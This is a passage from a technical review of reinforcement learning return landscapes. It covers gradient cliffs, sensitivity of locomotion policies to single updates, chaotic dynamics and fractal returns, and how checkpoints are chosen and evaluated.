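Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, sampled many directions instead of drawing two. For each random direction d of length 1, they evaluated the policy at θ + αd and θ − αd and recorded the two changes in return, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. If the landscape is approximately quadratic near θ, then

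$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = 2\alpha\,\nabla R(\theta)^{\top} d, \qquad \Delta^+ + \Delta^- = \alpha^2\, d^{\top} H d$$

where ∇R is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The slope changes sign when the direction is reversed and the curvature does not, so subtracting isolates one and adding isolates the other.

Suppose a policy returns 3,000, and moving its parameters by equal steps in opposite directions along a line gives returns of 2,950 and 3,010. The changes are −50 and +10. The slope contributes −30 and +30, and the curvature lowers both sides by 20. Repeating this for many directions gives a histogram of slopes and another of curvatures.

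The formulas give misleading results for sudden drops. If the return falls by 2,000 on one side and stays the same on the other, they give the same result as for a smooth surface with a slope term of 1,000 and a curvature term of −1,000.

Researchers often credit entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, with better exploration. Ahmed and colleagues used the method to test whether it also changes the landscape. They began with a 5 × 5 grid world, small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Even without noise in the gradient, about 25 percent of starting points led to the worse of two solutions. None did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually withdrew it.

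They then trained linear policies with a few hundred parameters on three simulated robots and directly set the amount of random noise in the actions. On the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, policies trained with more action noise ended with returns 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with a noise level of 0.1. The best learning rate at a noise level of 1 was ten times the best one at 0.1.

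One poor Hopper solution illustrates why. Without action noise, its return curved downward in about 85 percent of the sampled directions. At a noise level of 1, Ahmed and colleagues could distinguish almost none of the curvatures from sampling error, and the return rose all the way along a straight line to a much better policy. On HalfCheetah, however, action noise hardly changed the landscape or the final returns. They note that they would have reached a different conclusion about entropy if they had tested only the other two robots.

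The smoothing applies to the average return of the noisy policy. The return surface around the same Hopper parameters is still sharply curved when the policy runs without action noise. Entropy regularization can therefore make training easier without making the final deterministic policy less sensitive to parameter changes.

### Cliffs along the policy gradient

*Cliff Diving*, by Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), is the broadest of these early surveys. They drew slices, which they call reward surfaces, for PPO policies in 27 environments: five classic control problems, ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. Both axes were random, filter-normalized directions. Simple tasks such as CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) had broad peaks that often filled the plot. The surfaces for Atari games with rare rewards were mostly flat or full of spikes.

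When Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 new agents on each of four tasks, the return surfaces for a given task looked very similar. The spikes are less certain because some of the return estimates are noisy. The standard error at a grid point averaged less than 10 percent of the mean return in 21 of the 27 environments, but it averaged 65 percent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

These plots take a lot of computation. A typical one had 31 × 31 = 961 points with 200,000 time steps each, or about 192 million time steps in total. Rahn and colleagues used one million per policy.

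The grid is also coarse compared with a training update. Between −1 and 1, neighboring points on an axis differ by 6.7 percent of the length of each unit's weight vector. A full Adam step changes the middle layer of the HalfCheetah network by about half a percent, so the nearest grid point is about 14 updates away. A narrow drop in return between grid points would not appear in the plot.

Sullivan and colleagues next plotted the return along the policy gradient, which they estimated from a million time steps. The return often changed much faster in this direction than in a random one. This is partly true by definition, because the gradient is the direction of steepest ascent and a random direction in a large network is almost perpendicular to it. However, in several environments the return dropped sharply after a short distance along the gradient, where it should have risen.

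They considered whether the axis scaling had caused these drops, since filter normalization does not apply to gradients. One piece of evidence against this comes from InvertedDoublePendulum, where an agent balances two linked poles. The return fell much more quickly along the gradient than in the opposite direction, even though the scale is the same in both directions.

To select cliffs for an experiment, Sullivan and colleagues required two things:

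- The return falls by at least 50 percent within a distance of 0.04 along the normalized gradient.
- The drop is at least 25 percent of the range of returns across all checkpoints in that environment's plot, which makes a false alarm from noise less likely.

In a plot where returns range from 0 to 4,000, a policy that returns 3,000 is at a cliff if its return falls to 1,500 or less within a distance of 0.04. The 50 percent rule, like the left-tail probability, depends on where zero lies on the return scale. If the normalized gradient has a length of 1, then 0.04 is about half of a full Adam step for the HalfCheetah network, so a single update could reach such a cliff.

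Sullivan and colleagues found occasional cliffs in almost every environment. The most extreme ones were in easy tasks such as CartPole, while return along the gradient directions was mostly flat and noisy in the harder Atari games. They do not report what share of checkpoints had a cliff, and they applied the rule only along gradients, so their evidence that gradient directions are more dangerous than random ones is visual.

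The researchers tested how algorithms behave near cliffs. They took 12 checkpoints with a cliff and 12 without, and trained from each for 2,048 time steps with PPO or A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm that does not clip its updates. They repeated this ten times per checkpoint under eight combinations of learning rate and batch length, and averaged the return over 1,000 episodes before and after each trial.

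A2C's average return fell by 0.3 to 8.5 percent at the cliff checkpoints. At the other checkpoints it rose by up to 4.4 percent, and it fell in only one of the eight settings. PPO's average return changed by no more than 0.4 percent at either kind of checkpoint.

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the cliffs are real and that PPO avoids them. The A2C results support the first conclusion well. The second is weaker, because PPO barely improved at the safe checkpoints either, and an algorithm that hardly changes its policy will not step off a cliff. They acknowledge that they did not isolate which part of PPO protects it, and that they deliberately chose some poor settings to make the algorithms step far enough. The experiment does not show how often cliffs harm a well-tuned agent.

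The averages also don't show how the loss varied across the 120 trials in each average. A2C's average loss of 7 percent in one setting could mean that every trial lost 7 percent, or that 17 trials lost half their return and the other 103 lost nothing.

### What two directions leave out

A problem that appears in a slice is stronger evidence about the full surface than the absence of one. Li and colleagues, who plot a loss to be minimized, point out that if a slice curves downward somewhere, the full surface does too, but that a slice can look like a simple bowl even when the full surface curves downward in some directions. Hämäläinen and colleagues similarly judge random slices to have fairly low sensitivity and high specificity, meaning that they miss some problems but seldom show one that doesn't exist.

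Saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, are especially easy to miss. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the expected curvature of a random slice depends only on the average curvature over all dimensions, so a few steep directions among thousands of flat ones barely show. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example in which the upward-curving directions outnumber the downward-curving ones by 100, and the saddle was visible in only about 0.5 percent of 10,000 random slices. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting along the directions of greatest positive and negative curvature instead.

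Sampling more random directions helps only up to a point. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a function of 10,000 parameters, nearly all of which are already at their best value of 0, while a few should be 2. If only one parameter should be 2, moving it 0.5 toward 2 improves the function by 1.75. A random perturbation of length 0.5 typically changes that parameter by only about 0.005 and makes the function worse by about 0.25, so the point would look like a peak even after thousands of random perturbations. Random sampling can miss a steep drop along a single direction in the same way, which is a reason to test actual training updates as well as random noise.

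Even when random perturbations do cause failures, a slice is an inefficient way to find them. Suppose a policy fails whenever its parameters move too far in one harmful direction, and 5 percent of Gaussian perturbations of a given size move them that far. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations. In a slice along two random Gaussian directions, the perturbations of that size form a circle, and the chance that any point on it crosses the threshold is

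$$e^{-1.645^2/2} \approx 0.26$$

About three-quarters of slices would therefore show no failures at that distance, and the rest would show them on about a fifth of the circle. All 961 points in a grid are combinations of the same two vectors, so they provide far less information than 961 separate draws would. About 48 of those separate draws would fail.

Researchers still draw slices. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) used them to compare ways of encoding actions, and found that the slices did not always explain which agents learned well. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies them to the loss of a critic, the network that estimates future reward. Nisioti and colleagues also draw return landscapes, but measure robustness using 64 perturbed copies of each policy.

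A cliff in a plot along the gradient shows that a collapse is possible, but not how likely one is when the batch is random. Sullivan and colleagues averaged over a million time steps to obtain one accurate direction, whereas the direction of an ordinary update varies with the batch.

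## Returns of locomotion policies after a single gradient step

Rahn and colleagues measured how often ordinary updates make a policy collapse. They tried a thousand separate updates on each policy, each computed from its own random batch, rather than following one accurate gradient, and recorded the return after every update. Their simulator and policies were deterministic, so sampling noise could not make the landscape look rougher than it was. Many policies' returns still varied widely across their updates.

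### The measurement and its cost

The policies came from TD3, SAC and PPO, each trained on four simulated robots in Brax: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each algorithm had 20 runs per robot, with ten checkpoints per run, which gives 600 policies per robot. TD3 and SAC trained for a million time steps, with checkpoints every 100,000 steps from step 50,000 to step 950,000. PPO trained for 60 million steps because it needs more experience to reach similar returns. The sample therefore includes both weak early policies and nearly fully trained ones.

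Every updated copy ran without exploration noise. The episodes took up to a million time steps per policy, or up to 600 million per robot and 2.4 billion for all four robots.

PPO needs even more simulation because it cannot reuse stored experience. In training, each of its batches came from 2,048 parallel simulations running for 16 steps each, or 32,768 steps. If the test used batches of the same size, collecting them took about 6.6 billion steps per robot, 33 times as many as running the updated policies.

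A single update also changes the policy more in PPO than in the other two algorithms. A PPO run of 60 million steps contains about 1,800 batches, whereas TD3 updates its policy about 500,000 times in a million steps. PPO's learning rate was nearly nine times as high. TD3 and SAC also used a larger constant in Adam's denominator (0.00015, against 0.00001 for PPO), which shortens the step for parameters with very small gradients. If PPO's policies have longer tails than TD3's on a given robot, longer steps may be the reason, so the measurement cannot rank the three algorithms by how rough the return landscape is around their policies.

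Rahn and colleagues also describe the PPO checkpoints inconsistently. They say the checkpoints are equally spaced over the 60 million training steps, but their list ends at 6 million. The list probably has a wrong exponent. If the list is correct, all the PPO policies come from the first tenth of training.

### Policies with the same mean and different tails

The main result is a set of scatter plots, which Rahn and colleagues describe as maps of the landscape. Each point is one policy, with its mean return after an update on the vertical axis and the standard deviation, skewness or left-tail probability (LTP) on the horizontal axis. Policies with the same mean differ widely in all three statistics, so the mean does not determine them. Some policies almost never lose half their usual return, while others lose it after up to roughly 10 percent of updates.

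Rahn and colleagues also published animations of matched pairs of policies, one pair for each robot:

| Robot and algorithm | Steadier policy: mean | Standard deviation | Noisier policy: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 5,152 | 442 | 5,142 | 2,042 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,713 | 117 | 1,721 | 820 |
| Ant, SAC | 2,548 | 536 | 2,609 | 1,659 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 2,241 | 94 | 2,229 | 922 |

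The means in each pair are within 2.5 percent of each other, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of 3 to 10. These examples were chosen deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate how common such differences are.

The paper examines two Hopper policies from SAC in more detail, with 10,000 updates for each. One policy hops with its body curved and is sometimes faster, but it is unstable, and its returns after an update have a thick left tail. The other stays upright and can be slower, and its returns cluster tightly around the mean. For each policy, Rahn and colleagues plotted the return over a plane spanned by two actual updates, extending three update lengths in every direction. The surface was rough around the curved gait and smooth around the upright one. Its general shape stayed much the same when they zoomed in on the plot twice, so a somewhat lower learning rate would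 probably not have kept the policy out of the rough region.

If two policies have the same mean return and one of them sometimes collapses, its other copies must on average do better than the mean, as most copies of policy B did in the earlier example. An evaluator who ran only the unperturbed policies would probably see a return close to that of most copies and would choose B over A. The usual score can therefore favor the more fragile policy.

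The maps show that noisy and quiet neighborhoods both exist at the same mean return, but not how common each is. Rahn and colleagues do not report the share of policies above any particular LTP. The ten checkpoints from each run also share a training history, so the 200 points for an algorithm provide much less information than 200 independent policies would.

A later measurement with different code suggests that the spread of returns after one update depends heavily on the robot. Jabs and colleagues trained PPO on the same four robots, with ten runs each, and found that the standard deviation of returns after one update averaged 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. The Walker2d average is close to the standard deviation of the noisier Walker2d policy in the table, which Rahn and colleagues chose as an example of instability. The comparison is rough because the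 table's policy was trained with TD3, but it suggests that large variation in returns after one update is not unusual for PPO on Walker2d.

### Other simulators and Atari games

To check whether the fragility was specific to Brax, Rahn and colleagues repeated the measurement with TD3 and SAC on five tasks from another simulator, the DeepMind Control Suite. In two tasks a four-legged robot walks or runs, and in the other three a humanoid stands, walks or runs. Policies with similar mean returns again differed in the spread of their returns.

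Like policy D in the earlier example, some policies on each of the three humanoid tasks had large positive skewness, which LTP cannot detect. This is expected of weak policies. In the running task, mean returns stayed below about 200 out of a possible 1,000, so for most policies an update could not lower the return much, but an occasional lucky one could raise it a lot.

Rahn and colleagues trained PPO five times on each of four Atari games (Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Seaquest) for 10 million steps, took ten policies from each run and tested 1,000 single updates on each policy. In most cases the returns varied considerably relative to their mean, so sensitivity to single updates is not confined to robots with continuous movements.

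LTP works less well for these games than for walking robots. A walking robot tends to either keep going or fall, so its returns form a main peak and a tail. Games probably have more outcomes in between. For example, a player can lose a life early and still collect points with the next one, so there may be no single usual score from which to measure a drop.

The Atari evidence is weaker in one respect. Atari emulators can randomly repeat the player's last action, a common way to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Rahn and colleagues do not say whether they switched this off. If they left it on, some of the variation came from this randomness rather than from the update.

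### Other starting states

All of these robot results use one starting state per task. To test other starting states, Rahn and colleagues used three TD3 runs on Ant and three on Walker2d, and averaged each state's LTP over all the checkpoints. The long tails remained, with no clear difference between states the agent had visited early in training and those it had visited late.

This shows that the failures don't depend on one awkward pose, but not whether an ordinary evaluation would have missed them. An ordinary evaluation starts each episode from a slightly different position, whereas this test starts every updated copy from exactly the same one. If 5 percent of the copies fall, it may be because 5 percent of updates produce bad policies, which fall from almost any starting position. But it may also be that every policy, including the original, falls from about 5 percent of starting positions,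 and each update only changes which positions those are.

If updates only change which positions lead to a fall, an evaluator could find the same failure rate without perturbing the parameters, by running the original policy from 1,000 slightly different positions. The expected return over those positions would already include the falls. Rahn and colleagues compare their results to the sensitivity to starting conditions that other researchers had found in CartPole, which makes this explanation worth testing. An evaluator could run each updated copy from many positions. If the copies' average returns were nearly equal, the updates would only have changed which positions lead to a fall.

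### Cloned policies

Reinforcement learning has noisy gradients and a target that shifts as the policy changes, and either might lead policies into regions of parameter space where small updates sharply change the return. Rahn and colleagues investigated this with behavior cloning, which trains a new network to copy a teacher's actions. This is supervised learning, with a fixed dataset and a correct answer for every example.

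They used ten TD3 runs on each of the four Brax robots and took five policies from each run as teachers. For every teacher, they collected the states the agent had visited up to that point in training and labeled each with the action the teacher would take. They then trained a new network to clone the teacher from these labels for a million gradient steps, saving ten copies along the way. To perturb a copy, they applied one more gradient step on the cloning loss, the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's.

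Cloning did not produce more stable policies. Averaged over the four robots, the clones had about the same LTP as the TD3 policies. Individual clones, however, did not reliably inherit the LTP of their own teachers:

| Robot | Correlation between teacher's and clone's mean return | Correlation between teacher's and clone's LTP |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| Ant | 0.994 | 0.763 |
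| Hopper | 0.753 | 0.449 |
| Walker2d | 0.973 | 0.218 |

On HalfCheetah, a fragile teacher almost always had fragile clones. On Walker2d, the clones closely matched their teachers' mean returns, but the teachers' LTPs account for only about 5 percent of the variance in the clones' LTPs (a correlation of 0.218). Hopper is harder to interpret because the clones did not match their teachers' mean returns very well either.

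Two Walker2d networks that behave almost identically may still respond differently to small parameter changes, but the test also changed the perturbation. A teacher's update followed the TD3 objective, while a clone's followed the cloning loss, and the directions of these updates may not be equally harmful. Adding the same kind of Gaussian noise to teachers and clones would have removed this difference. Sampling error also lowers a correlation, especially when many LTPs are close to zero. The similar averages are more informative because they show that policies trained by plain imitation were about as fragile, which makes it unlikely that the peculiarities of reinforcement learning updates are the main source of fragility.

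### Scoring the policy or its neighborhood

Rahn and colleagues claim that the returns around a policy represent its performance better than its own return does. The way training produces checkpoints supports this claim. Each checkpoint comes from applying one update, computed from a random batch, to the policy just before it, so its return is a single draw from the earlier policy's post-update return distribution.

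This matters most to researchers who compare training algorithms. Suppose each run ends in a neighborhood like that of the noisier Hopper policy in the table, where returns have a standard deviation of 820. If a researcher scores one checkpoint per run and averages five runs, randomness in the last update alone gives that average a standard error of 367. With 20 runs, the standard error is still 183. Averaging over many perturbed copies of each policy would remove most of this noise, but not the differences between runs.

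Some benchmarks already average over nearby policies, but only those along the training path. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching a simulated humanoid household tasks. It scores most of the trained methods by averaging the last five checkpoints of each run, with 100 episodes per checkpoint. Using the best checkpoint instead would have changed the ranking. On a task where the robot moves a plate between racks, ACT had the highest peak score among the methods with three runs, while Diffusion Policy had the highest average over the last five checkpoints.

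Picking the best score biases the result upward, which explains part of the difference. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50 percent and were each tested on 100 episodes with independent sampling errors, the best score would average about 59 percent. Averaging five checkpoints avoids this bias, but five are far too few to estimate how often a policy collapses.

By contrast, an operator who deploys one frozen policy can search for a checkpoint that works well, and it doesn't matter if the neighboring ones are worse, because users never encounter them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such a search at Microsoft, for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to suggest edits as a programmer types. The team tested checkpoints every 100 training steps on 19 important cases, then at shorter intervals, such as every ten steps,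 around the promising ones. In the two runs that led to released models, scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints, and the weakest checkpoints passed 14 cases. The team released the checkpoints from steps 690 and 590, which had the highest scores in their runs, after larger benchmarks, internal testing and randomized trials with users.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this kind of search works. They ran PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks and estimated the return of every policy along the way from 500 starting states. To describe how far a policy has slipped from the best one so far, they define degradation as

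$$\delta = \frac{\text{best} - \text{current}}{\text{best} - \min(\text{current},\ \text{average so far})}$$

where each term is a return. If the best policy so far returned 3,000, the average so far is 2,000 and the current policy returns 2,500, the degradation is 0.5. The median was 0.02 on a simple lunar-landing task, 0.23 on Hopper, 0.30 on Ant, 0.32 on HalfCheetah and 0.44 on Walker2d. Because these returns are averages over 500 starting states, a mere change in which states lead to a fall would largely cancel out. The drops indicate that updates really do make policies worse overall, although they build up over many updates and not just one.

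Echevarrieta and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing a policy: keeping the last one, or running five separate test episodes at intervals and keeping the policy that scored best. The tests added about 20 percent to the resources used in training. The tested choice was better than the last policy in 66 percent of cases with low degradation (below 0.25), 95 percent with medium degradation and 100 percent with high degradation (0.75 or above). This pattern follows partly from the definition of high degradation, which is that the last policy is far below the best. The typical gain was also smaller than one might expect from these percentages. Dividing training into three phases gave 21 combinations of task and phase. In 20 of them, the last policy typically achieved at least three-quarters of the possible improvement over the worst policy seen, and the tested choice did so in all 21.

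A search for one good policy can also account for rare failures without perturbing parameters. *For SALE* (2023) describes a method that keeps the policy with the highest minimum return, rather than the highest average, over a small number of training episodes. This favors a slightly slower policy that stays upright over one that usually does well but sometimes falls. It protects against the failures an operator will face when running the frozen policy.

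Most methods that train humanoid robots to follow recorded motions still run the simulator-trained policy unchanged on the real robot, according to *HumanoidNDM* (2026), which proposes to continue training on data from the real robot. When training continues on hardware, the performance of nearby policies matters directly because the robot has to run every intermediate policy. If 5 percent of updates produced a policy that made the robot fall, and that rate stayed constant, a robot that made 50 updates would run two or three such policies on average.

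*SLowRL* (2026) warns that simple fine-tuning on hardware can break the robot, and reports a safer method for a four-legged Unitree Go2 that jumps and trots. A separate recovery policy enforces the safety limits during training. Fine-tuning adds a low-rank matrix to each layer's weights. In the simplest case, this matrix is the product of one column and one row, so a layer with 256 × 256 weights requires adjusting 512 numbers instead of 65,536. This simplest case was enough to restore the policies' simulation performance. Compared with standard PPO, the method cut fine-tuning time by 46.5 percent and brought safety violations close to zero. An evaluator who wants to predict how such a robot will cope with fine-tuning should therefore perturb its policy with low-rank updates, preferably computed from real-robot data, since unrestricted updates in a simulator could give a very different failure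 rate.

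## How a small parameter change makes a working policy fail

An updated policy can lose half its usual return by earning less reward at every step, or by walking normally and then suddenly failing. The long left tails described in the previous section come mostly from sudden failures.

### A successful and a failing copy

For each of the four Brax robots, Rahn and colleagues randomly picked ten TD3 policies with a left-tail probability (LTP) above zero. They made many copies of each policy, applied a separate single update to each copy's parameters, and chose one successful copy and one failing copy. The successful copy had a return within 10 percent of the mean, and the failing copy had less than half the most common return.

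They then plotted the failing copy's cumulative reward against the successful copy's at each time step. If both copies collect reward at the same rate, the plot follows the diagonal. If the failing copy collected 40 percent as much as the successful one at every step, the plot would be a line with a slope of 0.4. Nearly all the plots began on the diagonal, and many then abruptly turned horizontal because the failing copy stopped collecting reward while the successful one continued.

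On Walker2d, the policy failed when the robot made a misstep and the episode ended. Images of one pair of working and failing copies show similar gaits until just before the fall. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so the failing copy got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and earned reward at its earlier rate. The plots for Hopper and Ant look similar. Across the four robots, some failing copies collected negative reward after the misstep.

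The selection rule guaranteed a large gap in return between the two copies but did not determine how the gap arose, so the abrupt turn is a real finding. But the rule excluded copies with moderate losses, such as 30 percent, and some of those may decline gradually.

### Why sudden falls produce a long tail

Suppose a robot earns 3 per step over 1,000 steps, and each updated copy has the same chance of falling at every step. A copy that falls at step t returns 3t, so the LTP counts only falls in the first half of the episode. If the LTP is 5 percent, another 4.75 percent of copies fall in the second half and return between 1,500 and 3,000. The failures are spread almost evenly between 0 and 3,000, while the remaining 90 percent return exactly 3,000. If each update instead made every step slightly worse, the peak at 3,000 would shift or widen without forming a separate tail.

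The LTP then depends on episode length. With 2,000 steps, the same copies would have an LTP of 9.75 percent, because every fall in the first 1,000 steps would now count. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) describes walking as metastable, meaning that a legged robot can walk for a long time but random disturbances will eventually make it fall. The LTP also does not count short interruptions, because a HalfCheetah copy that is stuck for 300 steps and then recovers loses only about 30 percent of its return.

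### How a small deviation grows

An update changes the robot's actions slightly, which leads to a slightly different state, to which the policy responds with another slightly different action. If each step multiplies the gap between two motions by the same factor, an initial gap d₀ grows to

$$d_t = d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

after t steps. The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. When it is positive, nearby motions separate, and when it is negative, they converge. In a real system the rate varies from step to step, and λ is the long-run average for a very small gap in the direction that grows fastest.

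Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for trained policies in the DeepMind Control Suite. With SAC and TD3, it was negative on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but positive for a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. With Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on the predictions of a learned simulator, it averaged 0.16 per step for walking and 0.034 for the cheetah. The exponent was zero in every environment when no policy acted, so the instability came from the policies' control and not from the bodies alone.

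They also shifted the starting torso angle of a SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees. The original and shifted motions differed clearly after 50 steps. An exponent of 0.16 would predict roughly this result, because the gap would double every 4.3 steps and grow about 3,000-fold in 50 steps, to 1.5 degrees. At the cheetah's rate, the same growth would take nearly 240 steps.

A parameter change differs from a shifted start because it adds a new deviation at every step. In a simple model where each step adds ε,

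$$d_{t+1} = e^{\lambda} d_t + \varepsilon, \qquad d_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

With λ = 0.16 and ε = 0.0005 degrees, the gap exceeds 15 degrees at step 54. Halving ε delays this by only about 4 steps, and dividing ε by 1,000 delays it by 43. A lower learning rate therefore gives little protection in a 1,000-step episode. If each step instead multiplied the gap by 0.9, the gap would never exceed 10ε, or 0.005 degrees.

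In practice, the gap stops growing once it is as large as the gait's normal range of movement. Young and Pugeault found that nearby motions of the walker, and of the cheetah, separate but stay within a limited region, which is the usual meaning of chaos. Two copies of a chaotic walking policy can therefore both keep walking, each at a different point in its stride. In their comparison of policies with and without a stabilizing method, a Dreamer V3 policy type trained to make the walker stand had the highest exponent, 0.17, but still earned 973 out of a possible 1,000. Chaos produces a left tail only if the motion also passes close to states from which the robot cannot recover.

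At a rate of 0.16, the gap between the two copies reaches full size within about 60 steps, so if one copy falls at step 600, the cause is probably not a deviation that grew steadily until then. The two copies have probably been at different points in similar gaits for a long time, and one happened to reach a state it could not handle.

Total reward can also vary widely when the parameters stay fixed. Young and Pugeault found this when they ran one SAC walking policy from starting states shifted by different amounts in a single direction, even though the policy did well on average. Their result makes it more plausible that many of the updates in Rahn and colleagues' test only changed which starting states lead to a fall, but it isn't conclusive because the two groups tested different policies in different simulators.

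### Failures without chaos

Some policies fail after small changes even though their dynamics are not chaotic. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) gives the example of a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to stay level. The policy must give both propellers equal thrust, or the quadrotor flips and falls. The return has a narrow spike at the best policy. When Wang et al. started training from that policy, the return dropped after one round and never recovered.

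*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) uses an even simpler model, in which the return is nearly perfect while a parameter stays within some distance of its ideal value and very low beyond that distance. If Gaussian perturbations have a standard deviation of half this distance, 4.6 percent of copies fail, compared with only 0.27 percent if it is a third of the distance. Smaller updates therefore help far more in this model than in a chaotic system.

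An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by repeating a test with smaller perturbations and checking whether the failure rate drops sharply. The return surface of the noisy Hopper policy in the previous section stayed rough when Rahn and colleagues zoomed in, which fits chaos better than a single cliff.

Errors can also compound in stable tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks where both the dynamics and the expert are smooth and stable, a broad class of imitating policies makes errors that grow exponentially with episode length. A policy that imitates the expert almost perfectly may still amplify small deviations that the expert would correct.

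### When the return stops being differentiable

Policy-gradient algorithms assume that the return has a gradient. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* when this assumption can fail. They consider a deterministic policy and a discounted return over an infinite episode. The states stay within a bounded region, and the dynamics, rewards and policy are Lipschitz, meaning their outputs change at most in proportion to the change in their inputs.

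At each step, the gap between two motions grows by a factor of e^λ, while discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by a factor of γ. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting wins, and a small deviation changes the return at most in proportion to its size. If λ is above −ln γ, Wang, Herbert and Gao can guarantee only that

$$|R(\theta) - R(\theta')| \le C\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1$$

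for θ' close to θ, where R is the discounted return and C is a constant. With p below 1, this allows infinitely steep slopes. At the common setting γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01, and every average exponent that Young and Pugeault report for standard Dreamer V3 is higher. For the walking policies p is about 0.06, so halving a parameter change lowers the bound on the change in return by only 4 percent.

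The bound allows the return to be non-differentiable but does not guarantee it. The reward must also differ between trajectories as they separate. If every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the motion is.

A deterministic variant of one of their examples shows how the derivative can fail to exist. The state s starts at 0, and at each step the policy moves it to 1.1s + b, clipped to [−1, 1], where b is a parameter. The penalty at each step is |s|, and γ is 0.99.

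- With b = 0, the state stays at 0 and there is no penalty.
- With b = 10⁻⁶, the state reaches 1 after 121 steps. The discounted penalties from then on add up to about 30, out of a possible 100.
- With b = 10⁻¹², the state reaches 1 after 266 steps, and those later penalties add up to about 7.

A parameter change a million times smaller still incurs almost a quarter of the penalty. The ratio of penalty to b rises from 30 million to 7 trillion and keeps rising as b shrinks, so the return has no derivative at b = 0. This system has only one such point, but a chaotic system can have them throughout the landscape, which then looks rough at every magnification, like a fractal.

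Real episodes are finite, and Wang, Herbert and Gao note that the return over a finite episode is provably smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. If the example ended after 200 steps, b = 10⁻¹² would barely reduce the return. But the return may be smooth only at scales far smaller than a training update. Over 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.16, a deviation could in principle grow by a factor of more than 10⁶⁹ before it reached the limits of the motion.

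Simulated robots may not have differentiable dynamics. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) identifies stiff contacts, discontinuities and chaos as features of physical systems that make gradients unreliable. A rule that ends an episode when the robot sinks too low also creates a discontinuity, because a tiny difference in height determines whether the robot can collect any more reward.

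To measure the roughness of the return, Wang, Herbert and Gao add Gaussian noise to the policy's parameters at several noise levels σ and plot the logarithm of the variance of the returns against the logarithm of σ. If the return is smooth with a nonzero gradient, halving σ halves the standard deviation of the returns, so the line has a slope of 2. They measured a slope of 1.98 for a pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated p, which is half the slope, at 0.43, so halving σ would reduce the standard deviation by only about 26 percent. These estimates used a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The policies had random parameters, so the figures do not describe trained policies.

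### Real jumps and sampling noise

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* found that the humanoid's return surface was jagged with returns averaged over few episodes per point and fairly smooth with many. Rahn and colleagues found jagged surfaces even without randomness. These results are compatible, because the average return over many random episodes can be smooth even if each episode's return jumps as the parameters change.

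In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found evidence of both in a single task, swinging up a pole on a cart. They simulated 1,000 trajectories with a learned stochastic model of the cart and fixed the random seed to make every trajectory repeatable. They then moved the policy's parameters along a random direction and computed gradients by differentiating through the trajectories. The gradients were accurate at one end of the line, but at the other end their variance was about 400,000 times as large, and an accurate estimate would have needed about 400 million trajectories.

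Parmas and colleagues call this the curse of chaos. The random seed was fixed, so different random draws could not explain the change. But gradient estimates that used only the trajectories' costs, without differentiating them, stayed accurate and agreed with the change in average cost over a larger parameter step. Parmas and colleagues consider this convincing evidence that the true average cost over all random outcomes is smooth.

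Averaging over starting positions removes the jumps completely if updates change only which positions lead to a fall, not how many. Suppose a policy returns 150 from 5 percent of positions and 3,150 from the rest at every nearby parameter setting. The expected return is then always 3,000, so its landscape is flat, even though the return from any single starting position jumps between 150 and 3,150 as the parameters change.

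If falls at neighboring parameter settings are independent, the average return over 21 episodes varies from one setting to the next with a standard deviation of 143. Over 1,187 episodes, the other count used in the humanoid plots, the standard deviation is 19. The variation is equally large whether the evaluator draws new starting positions at each setting or reuses the same 21, so the plots would look alike. The evaluator can rerun one setting with new random seeds and starting positions to check whether the jumps come from sampling noise or from the expected return itself. Jumps in the expected return will remain as the number of episodes grows.

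*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about statistical stability, the distribution of returns changes gradually in 1-Wasserstein distance even when individual trajectories separate exponentially. This distance is the average amount by which returns must move to turn one distribution into the other. The means of two distributions cannot differ by more than this distance, so the expected return also changes gradually.

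Averaging over many episodes cannot remove a failure that happens from nearly every starting position. The quadrotor flips wherever it starts if its rotors produce unequal thrust. Sullivan and colleagues found that some of their cliffs also remained after averaging.

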